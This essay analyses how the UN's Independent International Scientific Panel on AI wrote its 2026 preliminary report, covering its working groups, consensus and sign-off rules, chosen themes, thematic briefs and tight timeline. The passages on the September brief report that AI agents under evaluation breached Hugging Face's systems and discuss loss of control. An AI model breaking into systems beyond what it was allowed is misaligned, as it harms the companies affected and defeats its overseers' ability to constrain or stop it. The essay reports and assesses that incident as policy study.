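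The members agreed unanimously that everyone could read every group's drafts, attend its meetings and follow how it made decisions, because groups this small can easily become isolated. Five economists might share an assumption that a computer scientist would question, or two groups might write about the same problem without knowing it.

Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule, made sure that drafts circulated and raised problems at the weekly Panel meeting, which all 40 members could attend. Bengio stressed that facilitators had no more say than other members. Often another member of the group presented its work to the full Panel. This is a sensible precaution, because someone who both sets the timetable and reports back can gain influence without anyone intending it.

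The editorial group formed in Madrid included at least one volunteer from each of the seven working groups. It met every week to make urgent editorial decisions, keep the working groups informed about each other's work and pick up tasks nobody had taken on. Any other Panel member could join the meetings.

Of these arrangements, the editorial group probably had the most room to change the report's meaning. Even a small edit, such as changing "will" to "may", can alter a scientific claim and reverse how a government acts on it. Bengio did not explain whether the group had to bring such changes back to the full Panel. Its open meetings offered some protection, at least to members who had time to attend.

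The third chapter of the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI follows the groups' division of work, with seven sections, one for each group's theme. The second chapter is organized around eight broader findings that cut across the groups. One of these is that only a few companies and countries build the most advanced AI, which the sections on human rights and governance also mention. Neither co-chair told the Assembly who combined the groups' material into the eight findings.

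The list of references includes the same 2025 paper on machine translation in healthcare three times, under three different numbers. This is a trivial fault, and one would expect it if several groups brought their own lists and nobody had time to merge them, but it suggests that the final edit was quick.

Readers can't tell who wrote each section of the Panel's report. It lists the 40 members alphabetically by surname, with their countries, and they share responsibility for the whole. IPCC reports name each chapter's lead authors, so other scientists can see whose expertise a claim rests on. Shared authorship may protect a member whose government dislikes a passage, but it makes it harder to see whether specialists drafted a section on, say, child safety.

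### Two or three meetings a week

Bengio said most members had two or three meetings a week. Most weeks they had a working group meeting and the weekly panel meeting, and those in the editorial group had a third. About ten weeks passed between the Madrid retreat and publication on 1 July, so an ordinary member would have attended about 20 meetings and a member of the editorial group about 30. These figures exclude meetings before Madrid, the retreat itself, and the time members spent reading and writing between calls.

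These estimates may be a little high. If the seven working groups, the editorial group and the full Panel had all met weekly, they would have held nine meetings a week, or 90 in ten weeks. The report counts "over 60" virtual meetings for the whole period since March. Some groups probably skipped weeks, or the count leaves out some of the smaller meetings.

Even so, this was a lot of unpaid work for people who had full-time jobs and were spread across time zones from Chile to Australia. Ressa told the Assembly that every member had spent much more time on it than expected.

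The load also limited what the open-door rule could achieve. A member who wanted to follow every group would have had up to nine meetings a week. Most members must have relied on reading the other groups' drafts, and a busy one may have read only the parts closest to their own field. A sentence that nobody in its working group questioned could therefore have reached the final text after only five or six people had read it closely. The other members would have approved it by not objecting.

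This happens in most large collaborations, and it matters less for uncontroversial facts. But it is a reason to be careful about assuming that 40 scientists examined each claim.

### A sign-off without a veto

The members wrote collectively. Ressa said any of them could challenge the wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a particular wording. She said such dissent "stays visible", presumably within the Panel, where members could see each other's drafts.

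The Panel agreed to give each member time at the end of the process to read the report and sign off on it, which Bengio called "basically a go/no-go". This was meant to keep one member's objection from holding up the whole report, a worry raised in Madrid. A member who still disagreed could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not veto the majority's view, so the report would still come out.

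No member used this right. Bengio told the Assembly on 19 June that the members had managed to negotiate a text without a stated dissent, and that the option would stay open for later reports.

The Panel's rule is a reasonable compromise because a minority can't block the text but can present its objection to the same readers. If every member had a veto, one of the 40 could remove a finding that everyone else thought was sound, and a government or company that wanted it removed would need to persuade only that member. Under a plain majority vote, readers might never see the objection of a minority that turns out to be right.

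Several parts of the procedure are still unclear. Bengio said that the report sometimes had to stick to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, which on a 40-member panel could mean 21 people or 35. It's also unclear whether a member could dissent from a single sentence while approving the rest. Bengio introduced the problem as a dispute over one conclusion, but a "go/no-go" sounds like a decision on the whole document. He did not explain whether a dissenting member would be named, or how many refusals it would take before the co-chairs stopped calling the result a consensus.

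Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a more explicit rule while governments were still negotiating. Their paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed that an Advisory Council approve the final report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The council could also amend the wording, with a two-thirds vote on each change. Dissenting opinions could be recorded in notes. Morse, Trager and Lall pointed out that the General Assembly already requires a two-thirds majority for its most important questions.

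The Panel already relies on a majority as its last resort, so it could publish how large that majority must be and still prefer consensus. The drawback of a fixed number is that a finding passed by 27 votes to 13 looks like an election result, and members might start to count votes when they should be looking for better evidence.

### How one disputed sentence would pass through

The following case is invented, to show how the steps fit together.

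Suppose the group on economic implications writes, "AI will leave fewer jobs for young workers by 2030," and cites several studies of hiring in the United States. A member of the group on health, education and agriculture objects that the studies cover a few office occupations in one rich country. She adds a study from India that found no such effect.

The economists discuss it at their next meeting, which she attends. Three of them want to keep the sentence, two want to weaken it, and the facilitator's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's. Since they can't agree, the facilitator raises the problem at the weekly panel meeting, where one of the economists presents both sides. Most members prefer a weaker version: "Young workers in some occupations may find fewer openings."

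A week before the deadline, someone notices that the executive summary still has the original wording. All 40 members won't meet again in time, so the editorial group corrects it on a call. The woman who first objected joins to make sure the two versions match.

At the final sign-off, one economist still thinks the weaker sentence hides a serious danger. He can accept the report because he agrees with nearly all of it, or he can refuse and have his disagreement stated at the end. In either case, the weaker sentence stays as long as the majority supports it.

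This economist would probably sign. If he refused, he would be the only one of 40 colleagues to dissent publicly, over one sentence, after months of work together.

The report is cautious about AI's effects on the labour market. It says that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about them, and that early-career workers are "potentially exposed". There is no public record of how the members chose this wording.

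### What "broad consensus" covers

The report claims a "broad consensus" but doesn't require every member to endorse every point. It then says that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. "Unilateral" means one-sided, so the authors almost certainly meant "unanimous". The error is unfortunate because this is the only passage that defines how far the authors agree.

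The disclaimer also makes the sign-off less informative. A member who objects to a few sentences can still approve the report in good faith, because the disclaimer covers those objections. So the lack of stated dissent means that no one disagreed strongly enough to go public, but members may have had milder disagreements.

The Panel's members clearly had some disagreements. Ressa told the Assembly about "moments of hair-tearing frustration", but said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part and that members from every region had easily agreed on most issues. She described the debate as one "from risks to opportunities". The report doesn't show where the members stood in that debate or which passages it changed.

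She said governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She argued that 40 scientists who must agree will move toward positions in the centre, so the published text is milder than what many of them think.

Ressa's description would hold if every member had to accept every sentence, because the most sceptical member would then set the limit and all the others would have at least as much concern as the text expresses. But the rule Bengio described allows a majority to go ahead without the sceptics, some of whom may think the report is too alarming. Ressa's description fits the first report better than it fits the rule, because the members negotiated until nobody registered a dissent. A later report with a few dissents might express much more concern than the most sceptical members would accept.

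The same pressure should also have weakened hopeful claims. If cautious members could soften a warning about loss of control, others could do the same to a claim about benefits for medicine. Ressa spoke only about concern, but by her reasoning the optimism in the report is also a minimum.

Tucker and colleagues argue that the report presents a smoothed consensus, even though it says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. They see disagreement among 40 experts from different fields as normal and useful, and think an independent panel should make it visible. They want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority views. They also want the report to set out each position and its evidence where scientists differ, and to use consistent terms for how certain a finding is.

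The charge is partly fair, but the report does include disputes among researchers. It says that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy diverge because they make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and what new tasks will appear. It notes that some experts blame AI-enabled interference for recent election incidents, while others contest this. It also lists subjects on which the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the risk that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons.

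Readers learn from these passages that a dispute exists, but much less about who holds which view and why. The passage on economic forecasts, for example, gives no range of figures, so an official planning a budget would learn that economists disagree but not whether they differ by a tenth of a percentage point of growth or by several points. Tucker and colleagues are right that such a reader would find a description of the competing positions more useful than a sentence on which everyone could agree.

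Others see the agreement as the main achievement. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, praises the members for reaching a high degree of scientific consensus in a very short time. The analysis says the Panel's report moves AI governance from a competition of opinions toward shared evidence, and treats the list of evidence gaps as a sign of responsible science.

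Governments that distrust each other may find it useful that scientists from China, the United States, Russia and Iran could put their names to one text. But the value of that agreement depends on how the members reached it. If 38 of the 40 members supported every main finding, the Panel would have a strong reason to publish that figure. Without a threshold for "broad" agreement, even a sympathetic reader has to take the word on trust.

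### Why governments do not approve the text

At the IPCC, governments help to define the questions and review the drafts, and they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Tucker and colleagues call this approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem, and say it's unclear whether states filter the AI Panel's reports in a similar way. On paper, it's fairly clear that they don't, because nothing in the resolution or the FAQ lets governments or the UN approve the findings. The June briefing also suggests this, since governments apparently had no draft 12 days before publication. South Korea's representative said the co-chairs had shared only the "skeletons" of the report, and asked for the text before the Global Dialogue. Pakistan wanted early clarity on the report's scope.

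Under line-by-line approval, the United States and China might both have objected to the report's statement that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. They might also have objected to its warning that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". The AI Panel did not have time for even an easy negotiation, and Oweke writes that approval at the IPCC has become steadily harder as climate change has become more politicized.

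But governments that approve a text line by line have also accepted it, so a minister can't easily dismiss an IPCC summary that the ministry's own delegates helped to word. No government has accepted the AI Panel's findings in this way, so any government that dislikes them can dismiss them as the opinion of 40 individuals. The United States' objections in February suggest that it might do so.

The IPCC's longer cycle also leaves time for experts who did not write the drafts to review them. At the AI Panel, the same 40 people wrote, reviewed and approved the report. The resolution allowed them to consult outside experts informally, but the co-chairs did not describe any outside review of the draft. Bengio said only that the Panel might set up a way to consult experts and stakeholders in future. The report describes itself as a foundation for wider consultation, so most of the outside checking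 comes after publication.

This seems a more serious weakness than the lack of government approval, and it would be easier to fix. Outside scientists could comment on a draft without giving any state a say in the wording. The Panel could then publish the comments and its replies, as the IPCC does. Tucker and colleagues propose something similar, with records of the evidence submitted and of the Panel's responses to experts.

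### Faster papers, same rules?

The co-chairs described the sign-off as a procedure for the preliminary report and did not tell the Assembly whether it also applies to thematic briefs. Oweke writes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, but the resolution applies the same principles of scientific credibility and rigour to both.

The Panel released its first brief on 21 September 2026. The brief deals with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief came out as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York.

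The press release attributes the findings to "the Panel" as a whole, without explaining how the members agreed on them. Some of its language is stronger than the July report's. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", while the July report said that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI were lacking. All 40 members may have read and approved the brief, but they had only weeks to assess a new and disputed event, and a smaller group could have done most of the work.

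More briefs will follow. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University, lists them among the materials that can guide preparations for the next Global Dialogue on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments will use the briefs to decide what to discuss there, and stating in each brief how many members approved it would help them judge how much to rely on it.

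## What the Panel chose to study

In spring 2026, the Panel's members chose seven broad themes to study. Resolution 79/325 had already restricted them to assessing existing research, excluded military AI, and required their reports to be useful to policymakers without prescribing policy. Since July, they have also published two thematic briefs, neither on a subject in the list of planned briefs they had just announced.

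### Only what someone has already studied

The Panel can report only what other people have found, and researchers have studied some places much more than others. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the economic evidence comes mostly from the United States, Europe and English-language uses of AI. Its main examples of measured effects on employment are from the United States and Denmark. In June, Bangladesh's representative asked about job losses in garment making, freelancing and outsourced office work, but the Panel can't say much about those until someone does the research.

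The evidence also arrives late. Bengio told the General Assembly that studies take months or years, and that companies release products without waiting for them. Some of the evidence governments wanted would be missing from the report "simply because it doesn't exist yet", according to UN Transcripts.

A third difficulty is who produces the research. Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel warns about developers testing the safety of their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Their criticism is too harsh on the report's charts of AI progress, which use data from Epoch AI and METR, two research organizations that don't build the models. It fits the passage on cyberattacks better, because the Panel relies there partly on the American company Anthropic's own account of its model Mythos, which is unusually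 good at finding flaws in software.

Before the Panel had any members, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at the United Nations University, suggested how it could get better data. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, 2025), she proposed that outside observatories, such as those of the OECD and UNESCO, measure AI risk country by country and send the results to the Panel. Governments could also assess themselves and report to the UN, as they do on epidemics. She expected the Panel to begin with a global assessment because it had so little time, and the Panel did begin with one.

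She also wanted a method that the Panel could repeat every year, since governments can't tell whether their policies reduce a risk unless someone measures it the same way twice. The July report has no such measure. Measuring every risk would be hard, since a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already listed 1,600 AI risks when she wrote. But a few indicators would be enough to start with, and each year without them makes later comparisons harder.

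The Panel is limited to existing research, and its first thematic brief stretched that limit. The brief covers the breach of Hugging Face, which had happened only that summer, so there can't have been much research on it. According to the Panel's press release, the brief considers the incident alongside wider research on whether AI agents follow instructions. That is still analysis of existing evidence, though it's closer to an accident investigation than to a literature review.

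### Criminal hackers but not armies

At the June briefing, Russia said the report should deal only with non-military AI. Bengio replied that the members had left out military applications, as their mandate required. But he said the report would cover the security issues that cyberattacks raise outside the military, including their use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. He said the most advanced AI systems now allow people without expertise to launch such attacks.

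The Panel therefore draws the line according to who uses a technology and for what purpose. The report likewise covers the danger that non-state actors will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but excludes the same technologies "to the extent that they concern military domain".

This works well enough for a gang that steals bank details or an army that buys targeting software, but less well for an army's hacking unit that shuts down a hospital, or for criminals whom a government pays or protects. Victims often don't learn who attacked them for months, if ever, and the Panel has not published a rule for such cases.

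Armies and criminals can exploit the same software flaws. The report describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers remotely crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Panel can explain how AI finds such flaws, which is probably the most useful part for governments that want to protect their hospitals and power stations. But its account of the danger is incomplete by design, because it can't assess what happens when states use these flaws against each other.

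The press release for the September brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security" because a local failure could spread across borders. At the UN, that phrase usually refers to states acting together against threats to peace, which is the Security Council's work. The Panel probably meant it more loosely, but a government that wants the Panel to keep strictly to civilian matters could still object to the wording.

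### Evidence without recommendations

China and other countries still asked for recommendations after Bengio had explained his refusal to make them. The Philippines wanted specific recommendations for developing countries, and Kenya said it looked forward to the Panel's recommendations. Not all developing countries agreed. India endorsed the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which had also asked for recommendations, but said the Panel should avoid "policy prescription". Switzerland took a similar position.

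It's easy to see why some governments kept asking. A ministry with a large technical staff can turn a summary of the evidence into a policy by itself, but one with two people working on AI may need someone to tell it what to do first. Algeria's representative, for instance, asked where countries with limited resources should focus.

The EU and the UK asked what the Panel would do when its findings clearly pointed to a need for action. Bengio drew his answer from risk management. He said the Panel can tell governments how much is at stake and how uncertain the evidence is, and governments can then decide how cautious to be. So the Panel may report that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI, but it may not tell governments to ban such AI.

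The preliminary report sometimes goes further and favours one policy over another. It says that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that a ban on all use of generative AI by minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare. It also says the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it.

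One could defend them as conditional advice. If a government wants to protect children without taking away a useful tutor, the evidence may well favour safer products over a ban, and scientists can say so without choosing the goal. But the report often leaves out the condition, which makes its findings hard to distinguish from recommendations.

A milder passage may be more awkward politically. The report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and says that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres proposed, may help pay for development. The wording is careful, but because the UN created the Panel and supplies its staff, a government that already suspects the UN of wanting a larger role in AI would find some support for that view here.

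Eryk Salvaggio, who wrote the Tech Policy Press critique of the report's definition of AI, sees a political drawback to that caution too. He argues that the Panel took a political position by leaving developers out of the definition, apparently to be neutral. He makes an exception for a sentence in which the Panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. That sentence is good evidence that the Panel can say who causes a problem without prescribing a remedy.

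### The seven themes

In April, before the Madrid retreat, the subjects under discussion still ranged widely. Mennatallah El-Assady, a Panel member at ETH Zurich, spoke to Lennon and Mohamed about when people should stay involved in automated decisions, how to include more cultures and languages in AI models, and how to mark AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. All three subjects appear in the July report, although it mentions marking content only briefly.

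The table lists the seven themes under the names used on the Panel's web page for its *Preliminary Report*. The last column gives the length of each theme's section in the report's third chapter, including charts and case studies, to the nearest half page.

| Theme | What it covers | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | How current AI works, how fast it is improving, where it may go next | 4 |
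| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | Where AI already helps, and what local conditions it needs | 2 |
| Economic implications | Productivity, jobs, wages, who receives the gains | 1.5 |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Cyberattacks, control of AI systems, energy, water, minerals, waste | 2.5 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Surveillance, discrimination, persuasion, deepfakes in elections | 3 |
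| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Neglected languages, AI companions, mental health, sexual abuse material | 2.5 |
| Management, governance and reliability | Testing, human oversight, rules and standards, open-source AI | 2.5 |

Bengio told the General Assembly that the members had picked the "most pressing policy-relevant themes" for governments to address together. He said they wanted the parts of the large scientific literature that mattered for coming policy decisions. Ressa said they had organized the report around the questions the world is asking rather than academic convention.

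This is a sensible test, but it doesn't explain much about the Panel's choices, because the seven themes are so broad that almost any question about civilian AI fits under one of them. The harder choices came later, when each group had to decide what to put into two or three pages. The report says it covers "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but doesn't explain how the members identified them.

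The Panel seems to have given the environment little attention at this stage. The environment shares a group with security, though the two have little in common apart from the data centres. The section's opening summary doesn't mention the environment, while a case study on cyberattacks takes up more than a page. Energy, water, greenhouse gases, minerals and electronic waste share one bullet point and a paragraph in the later list of evidence gaps. Nepal's representative had asked how the Panel could help to move AI computing towards renewable energy, but the report doesn't address this.

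Disability is a clearer omission. The United Arab Emirates asked in June whether the report would cover the inclusion of people with disabilities, since the co-chairs had not mentioned it. Neither co-chair answered. The published report mentions accessibility and assistive technologies in passing but has no passage on disabled people. The country also asked about humanitarian work, and the report includes a case study on using AI forecasts to send cash or food before a harvest fails.

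### What governments wanted

The June briefing came too late for governments to change much in the first report, but their requests are a guide to what they will expect from the briefs and the next annual report.

India accepted that risks deserve careful study but wanted the Panel to give equal attention to the ways developing countries can benefit from AI. Morocco made nearly the same request. By page count, the July report does not give benefits equal attention. Only one of its seven themes, societal applications, is mainly about benefits, and that section is one of the shortest. Other sections discuss benefits, including those of AI companions and open-source models, usually alongside the risks.

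China repeated its February request that capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and systems, be a core item. It also wanted countries to share AI knowledge and release more AI technology openly. The Group of 77 and China asked about financing, technology transfer and intellectual property barriers. Acting on these would cost rich countries and their companies more than providing training.

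The UK also supported capacity-building, but more narrowly. It favoured access to scientific expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone". Above all, it wanted the Panel to focus on core scientific questions, such as how AI spreads through an economy and what happens when critical sectors adopt it.

Russia said the Panel should focus on the interests of the "global majority", a term for the countries outside the West, and on digital inequality. It complained that a small group of states holds most of the infrastructure, technology and expertise. The Panel had already met much of this request, because three of its eight main findings concern the concentration of AI and the divide between countries. Russia also asked about human oversight and about AI that improves itself. Bengio said the report dealt with self-improvement only "very briefly" and that the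 subject deserved more.

The EU was the most specific, proposing nine subjects for thematic briefs. It also suggested that the other briefs cover AI's positive effects, a practical way to address India's concern without separate reports on those effects.

The UK asked how the Panel would rank its research questions over its three-year mandate, but nobody answered. With 40 unpaid members and requests from dozens of governments, the Panel can't study everything. If governments knew the order of work, they could at least see when their own subjects would come up.

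### Briefs planned and briefs published

Ressa told the General Assembly which briefs the members had discussed, shortly after the EU read out its own list. The July report repeats her list almost exactly. The table compares the two lists with what the Panel had published by late November 2026.

| Subject | On the EU's list | On the Panel's list | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
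| Children | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether governance instruments work | No | Yes | No |
| Space, quantum technology, courts, financial markets | No | Yes | No |
| Human rights due diligence | Yes | No | No |
| Education | Yes | No | No |
| Labour markets | Yes | No | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | No | No |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | Yes | No | No |
| Recent developments in AI | Yes | No | No |
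| AI's contribution to development and well-being | Yes | No | No |
| AI agents and loss of control | No | No | 21 September |
| Capacity-building | No | No | November |

The lists share only two subjects, the environment and children. Part of the reason may be that the Panel preferred to use briefs for subjects it had neglected, since the July report already covers education, jobs and cybersecurity. That would explain the choice of space, quantum technology and the courts, which fit poorly into the seven themes. It's less clear who needed briefs on these three soon, since no government at the briefing asked for one.

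Publishing on other subjects was consistent with the Panel's stated plans. Its list covered subjects "including but not limited to" those named, and it had said that it would issue briefs on pressing issues as they arose. The breach of Hugging Face was one such issue, and an annual report would have covered it almost a year late.

The first brief, on AI agents, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. According to the press release, the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable. It also reviews practices that governments or companies could adapt from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reports and independent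 scrutiny.

The second brief responds to requests from developing countries and examines how countries can build AI capacity. It finds that training the most advanced models is only one of several routes. Countries can also use existing systems or adapt openly available ones, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports. The brief finds that data and the rules for managing it are the most reusable but currently attract the least investment. A country can adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented computers and carefully chosen local data.

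The brief appeared just before a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua dates the brief to 22 November, while *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from the UN's innovation network (UNIN), dates it to 20 November. The accounts of the brief don't mention technology transfer or new financing, so it may have fit the UK's idea of capacity-building better than the Group of 77's.

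Press coverage of this brief showed how easily a finding can be reported as a recommendation. The notice from UNIN says that test questions written with native speakers "allow countries to assess" how well AI works in their languages. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) says that the Panel "advises" countries to test models in local languages before using them in public services and "recommends" adapting existing technology. Boechat relied partly on another news site, and the Panel can't control headlines. But her reading is natural, because when a scientific panel reports that a test reveals dangerous errors, few officials will think it is neutral about whether they should run the test.

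### Did advanced AI crowd out the rest?

Tucker and colleagues wrote their criticism before either brief came out. They questioned the emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk, and argued that the report gives "much thinner treatment" to inequality and to the harms existing systems already cause.

The page counts don't support that second claim very well. The two sections on human rights and on culture and children take up 5.5 of the chapter's 18 pages and deal mostly with current harms. The section on AI science is the longest, at four pages, but charts and a diagram fill a large part of it. Security, including the environment, takes up 2.5 pages. The passages on how fast AI is advancing and on AI agents together make up roughly a quarter of the eight main findings. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice before the references.

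Space is a crude measure, however, and other evidence supports the critics. The report calls general-purpose AI its "main topic", although it also says that AI built for one task is already delivering measurable benefits and is easier to govern in fields such as medicine. The first of its eight findings is about rapidly advancing capabilities. The Panel's web page says the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Anyone who reads the web page but not the chapters would get the impression that Tucker and colleagues describe.

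Their criticism is stronger on existing law. They ask why the report dwells on the weakness of untested governance frameworks instead of building on rules already in operation. Their examples are the EU's AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and China's binding rules on algorithms. The report's main text names none of the four. It mentions that companies in the EU will have to report serious incidents, and says that evidence on whether governance instruments work "remains thin". The members may have thought that comparing particular laws would look like taking sides. The planned brief on governance instruments would still be a good place to name and compare them, so that governments can learn from them.

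The co-chairs had addressed balance in June, before this criticism appeared. Ressa said that the countries of the global South were well represented on the Panel and had a strong voice in looking for opportunities, while the scientists also knew the dangers. The report defines "balanced" as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This standard differs from India's because a panel could weigh every study fairly and still spend most of its pages on risks, if it found the most important evidence there.

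Bengio came closest to giving a reason for the emphasis on advanced AI when Poland and Latvia asked which risks were the most urgent and the least appreciated. Giving his own opinion, he said the world's "collective blind spot" is the range of ways the technology could develop. He said progress might stop or continue at its current rate, and countries should prepare for both. People find this difficult, he said, because it takes imagination to prepare for something that isn't in front of them.

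This is a good argument for studying advanced AI early. A serious loss of control might leave no time to gather evidence afterwards, whereas researchers can measure discrimination in hiring software while it is happening. But visible harm can be neglected too, especially when it falls on people with little influence, and a member who works on neglected languages could fairly call that neglect the blind spot. The choice depends on how bad and how likely each harm is, and how much a report could help. The public record doesn't show whether the Panel compared its topics in this way.

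The choice of briefs hasn't settled the dispute, since the first was about losing control of AI and the second about helping poorer countries use it. The Panel could answer most of the criticism with a page or two in its next annual report, listing the topics members considered, the ones they postponed and why. This would also give the United Arab Emirates an answer about disability.

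## How the first assessment was produced in four months

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting, but its members spent only part of that time writing. They first met in person on day 50. On day 108, Bengio told the General Assembly that they had already given their final sign-off.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
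| 12 February | General Assembly appoints the 40 members | |
| 3 March | First meeting, by video | 19 |
| 22 April | Retreat opens in Madrid | 50 |
| 19 June | Co-chairs brief the General Assembly | 58 |
| 1 July | Panel publishes its preliminary report | 12 |
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue in Geneva | 5 |

A note in the report mentions only "three months" of work since the first meeting. The report was published four months after that meeting, but three is about right if the note dates from early June, when the text must have been nearly finished. The members therefore had at most about eight weeks between Madrid and the sign-off. Ressa told the General Assembly that they had "roughly a month to argue this all out".

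### A deadline older than the Panel

The General Assembly set the deadline before the Panel had any members. Resolution 79/325 requires the Panel to present its annual report at the Global Dialogue and schedules the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good summit. The next session will accompany a UN forum on science and technology in New York, according to the United Nations. The Panel could not move either event, so if the members had needed until September, governments would have held their first Dialogue without a scientific report and waited until 2027 for one.

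The Dialogue opened 314 days after the Assembly adopted the resolution, and the UN took the first 170 of those days to recruit and appoint the members. It opened the call for candidates after a month, then took three months after the call closed to produce a list of 40. Reviewing 2,600 applications properly takes time, but it left the members less time for the report.

The IPCC's cycle of five to seven years is at least 15 times as long as the Panel's 120 days, but it produces several very long reports and includes repeated rounds of outside review. The IPCC finished its first assessment much faster, in August 1990, 21 months after its first meeting in November 1988. The closest precedent is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government announced in November 2023. Bengio's team published an interim version six months later.

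A slow assessment cycle would suit AI badly. A six-year assessment that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would still have two years to run. Minkara presents the yearly reports as a way to keep pace with the technology. However, the faster schedule gives the Panel less time to check its work.

### Three days in Madrid

The Madrid retreat opened on 22 April in the lower house of the Spanish parliament and lasted three days. Spain had helped lead the negotiations that created the Panel. The secretariat thanks the governments of Spain, Germany and Japan for their contributions.

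Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez spoke at the opening, and Guterres joined by video, according to *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), a news release from La Moncloa, the prime minister's office. The release calls this the Panel's "first meeting", but it was the first in person, according to the photo caption on the home page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

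In a political speech, Sánchez said that five companies control almost 60% of the global generative AI market, that the United States has 74% of the world's AI computing power, and that "silent colonialism" is under way. He wanted AI to be "governed by common rules for all". The Panel later published a similar figure for American computing power, 75%, but took it from research on the largest AI computing clusters. There is no sign that the speech influenced the report. Still, it was an awkward start for scientists who are not allowed to recommend policy, because their host had told them which policy he wanted before they had written their findings.

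The members did the important work at a private retreat in Madrid. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the retreat had allowed "crucial discussions on report structure and scope", according to UN Transcripts. He said all the members had helped to develop the structure, which they chose because it best fitted their mandate and the deadline. He didn't list the decisions they made in Madrid, so these have to be inferred from the report. They put eight broad findings before the detailed sections and limited the scope to what they considered most pressing. They also left Madrid with an editorial group and a rule for approving the text.

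IE University held a working dinner where its faculty asked members about risk assessment, public trust and the long-term effects of AI.

Bengio called the retreat "an unequivocal success" and asked governments to pay for more of them. The Panel depends on such contributions because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources. An earlier retreat might have helped even more, since the members had used 50 of their 120 days before they met in person. But it would have been hard to bring 40 people with full-time jobs to one city at two weeks' notice.

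### From annual report to preliminary report

The UN had originally promised a bigger report. After the appointments in February, Minkara wrote that the Panel would present its "first annual report" at the Dialogue in Geneva. In April, UN News (2026) called it a "first report", and IE University's account of the Madrid dinner called it a "first output". By 19 June it had become a preliminary report. The increasingly modest wording would fit a decision in Madrid or soon afterwards to scale back the report, but it's weak evidence because press officers choose such words loosely.

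Bengio told the General Assembly that "we decided to deliver a preliminary assessment", meaning the Panel, and gave scientific rigour as the reason. There is no sign that the members asked the Assembly or the Secretary-General for permission. The resolution does not provide for a preliminary report, but it also doesn't specify how complete an annual report has to be.

This leaves it unclear whether the Panel met its duty to report every year. Bengio said its first annual report would come in 2027. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) similarly promises a "first comprehensive report" that year. But the UN's web page for the preliminary report calls the 2027 edition the Panel's "next annual report", which implies that the July report was an annual report too. None of the governments that spoke in June objected to the change.

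The new label mainly changed what readers could expect. It let the members leave out subjects, admit what they didn't know and promise to revise the rest. They wrote that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". The same gaps would have looked like failures in a text labelled a full annual report.

UN officials did not always pass on this caution. In the press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the secretariat, said the report had put the realities of unequal access to AI on the record, "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel's members had independently reviewed existing research, but the co-chairs described no outside check of the draft. The report is also preliminary, so later evidence may overturn its findings.

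### The briefing of 19 June

The co-chairs presented their work to the General Assembly 12 days before publication. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's President, asked them to be "as candid as possible" and encouraged governments to ask difficult questions. Four groups of countries, 30 member states and the Holy See spoke, but the United States, which had voted against the Panel's membership, did not.

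Each group could speak for five minutes and each country for three, after which the microphone was switched off. Algeria's representative was cut off after asking the first of two questions.

Most speakers were warm. Romania's representative said the Panel was readier than governments were to look at AI from different angles. France urged the members not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Ethiopia's representative asked what gaps and methodological problems the members had run into and how they had dealt with them. The co-chairs talked about missing evidence in general but did not answer her directly.

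### What the report contains

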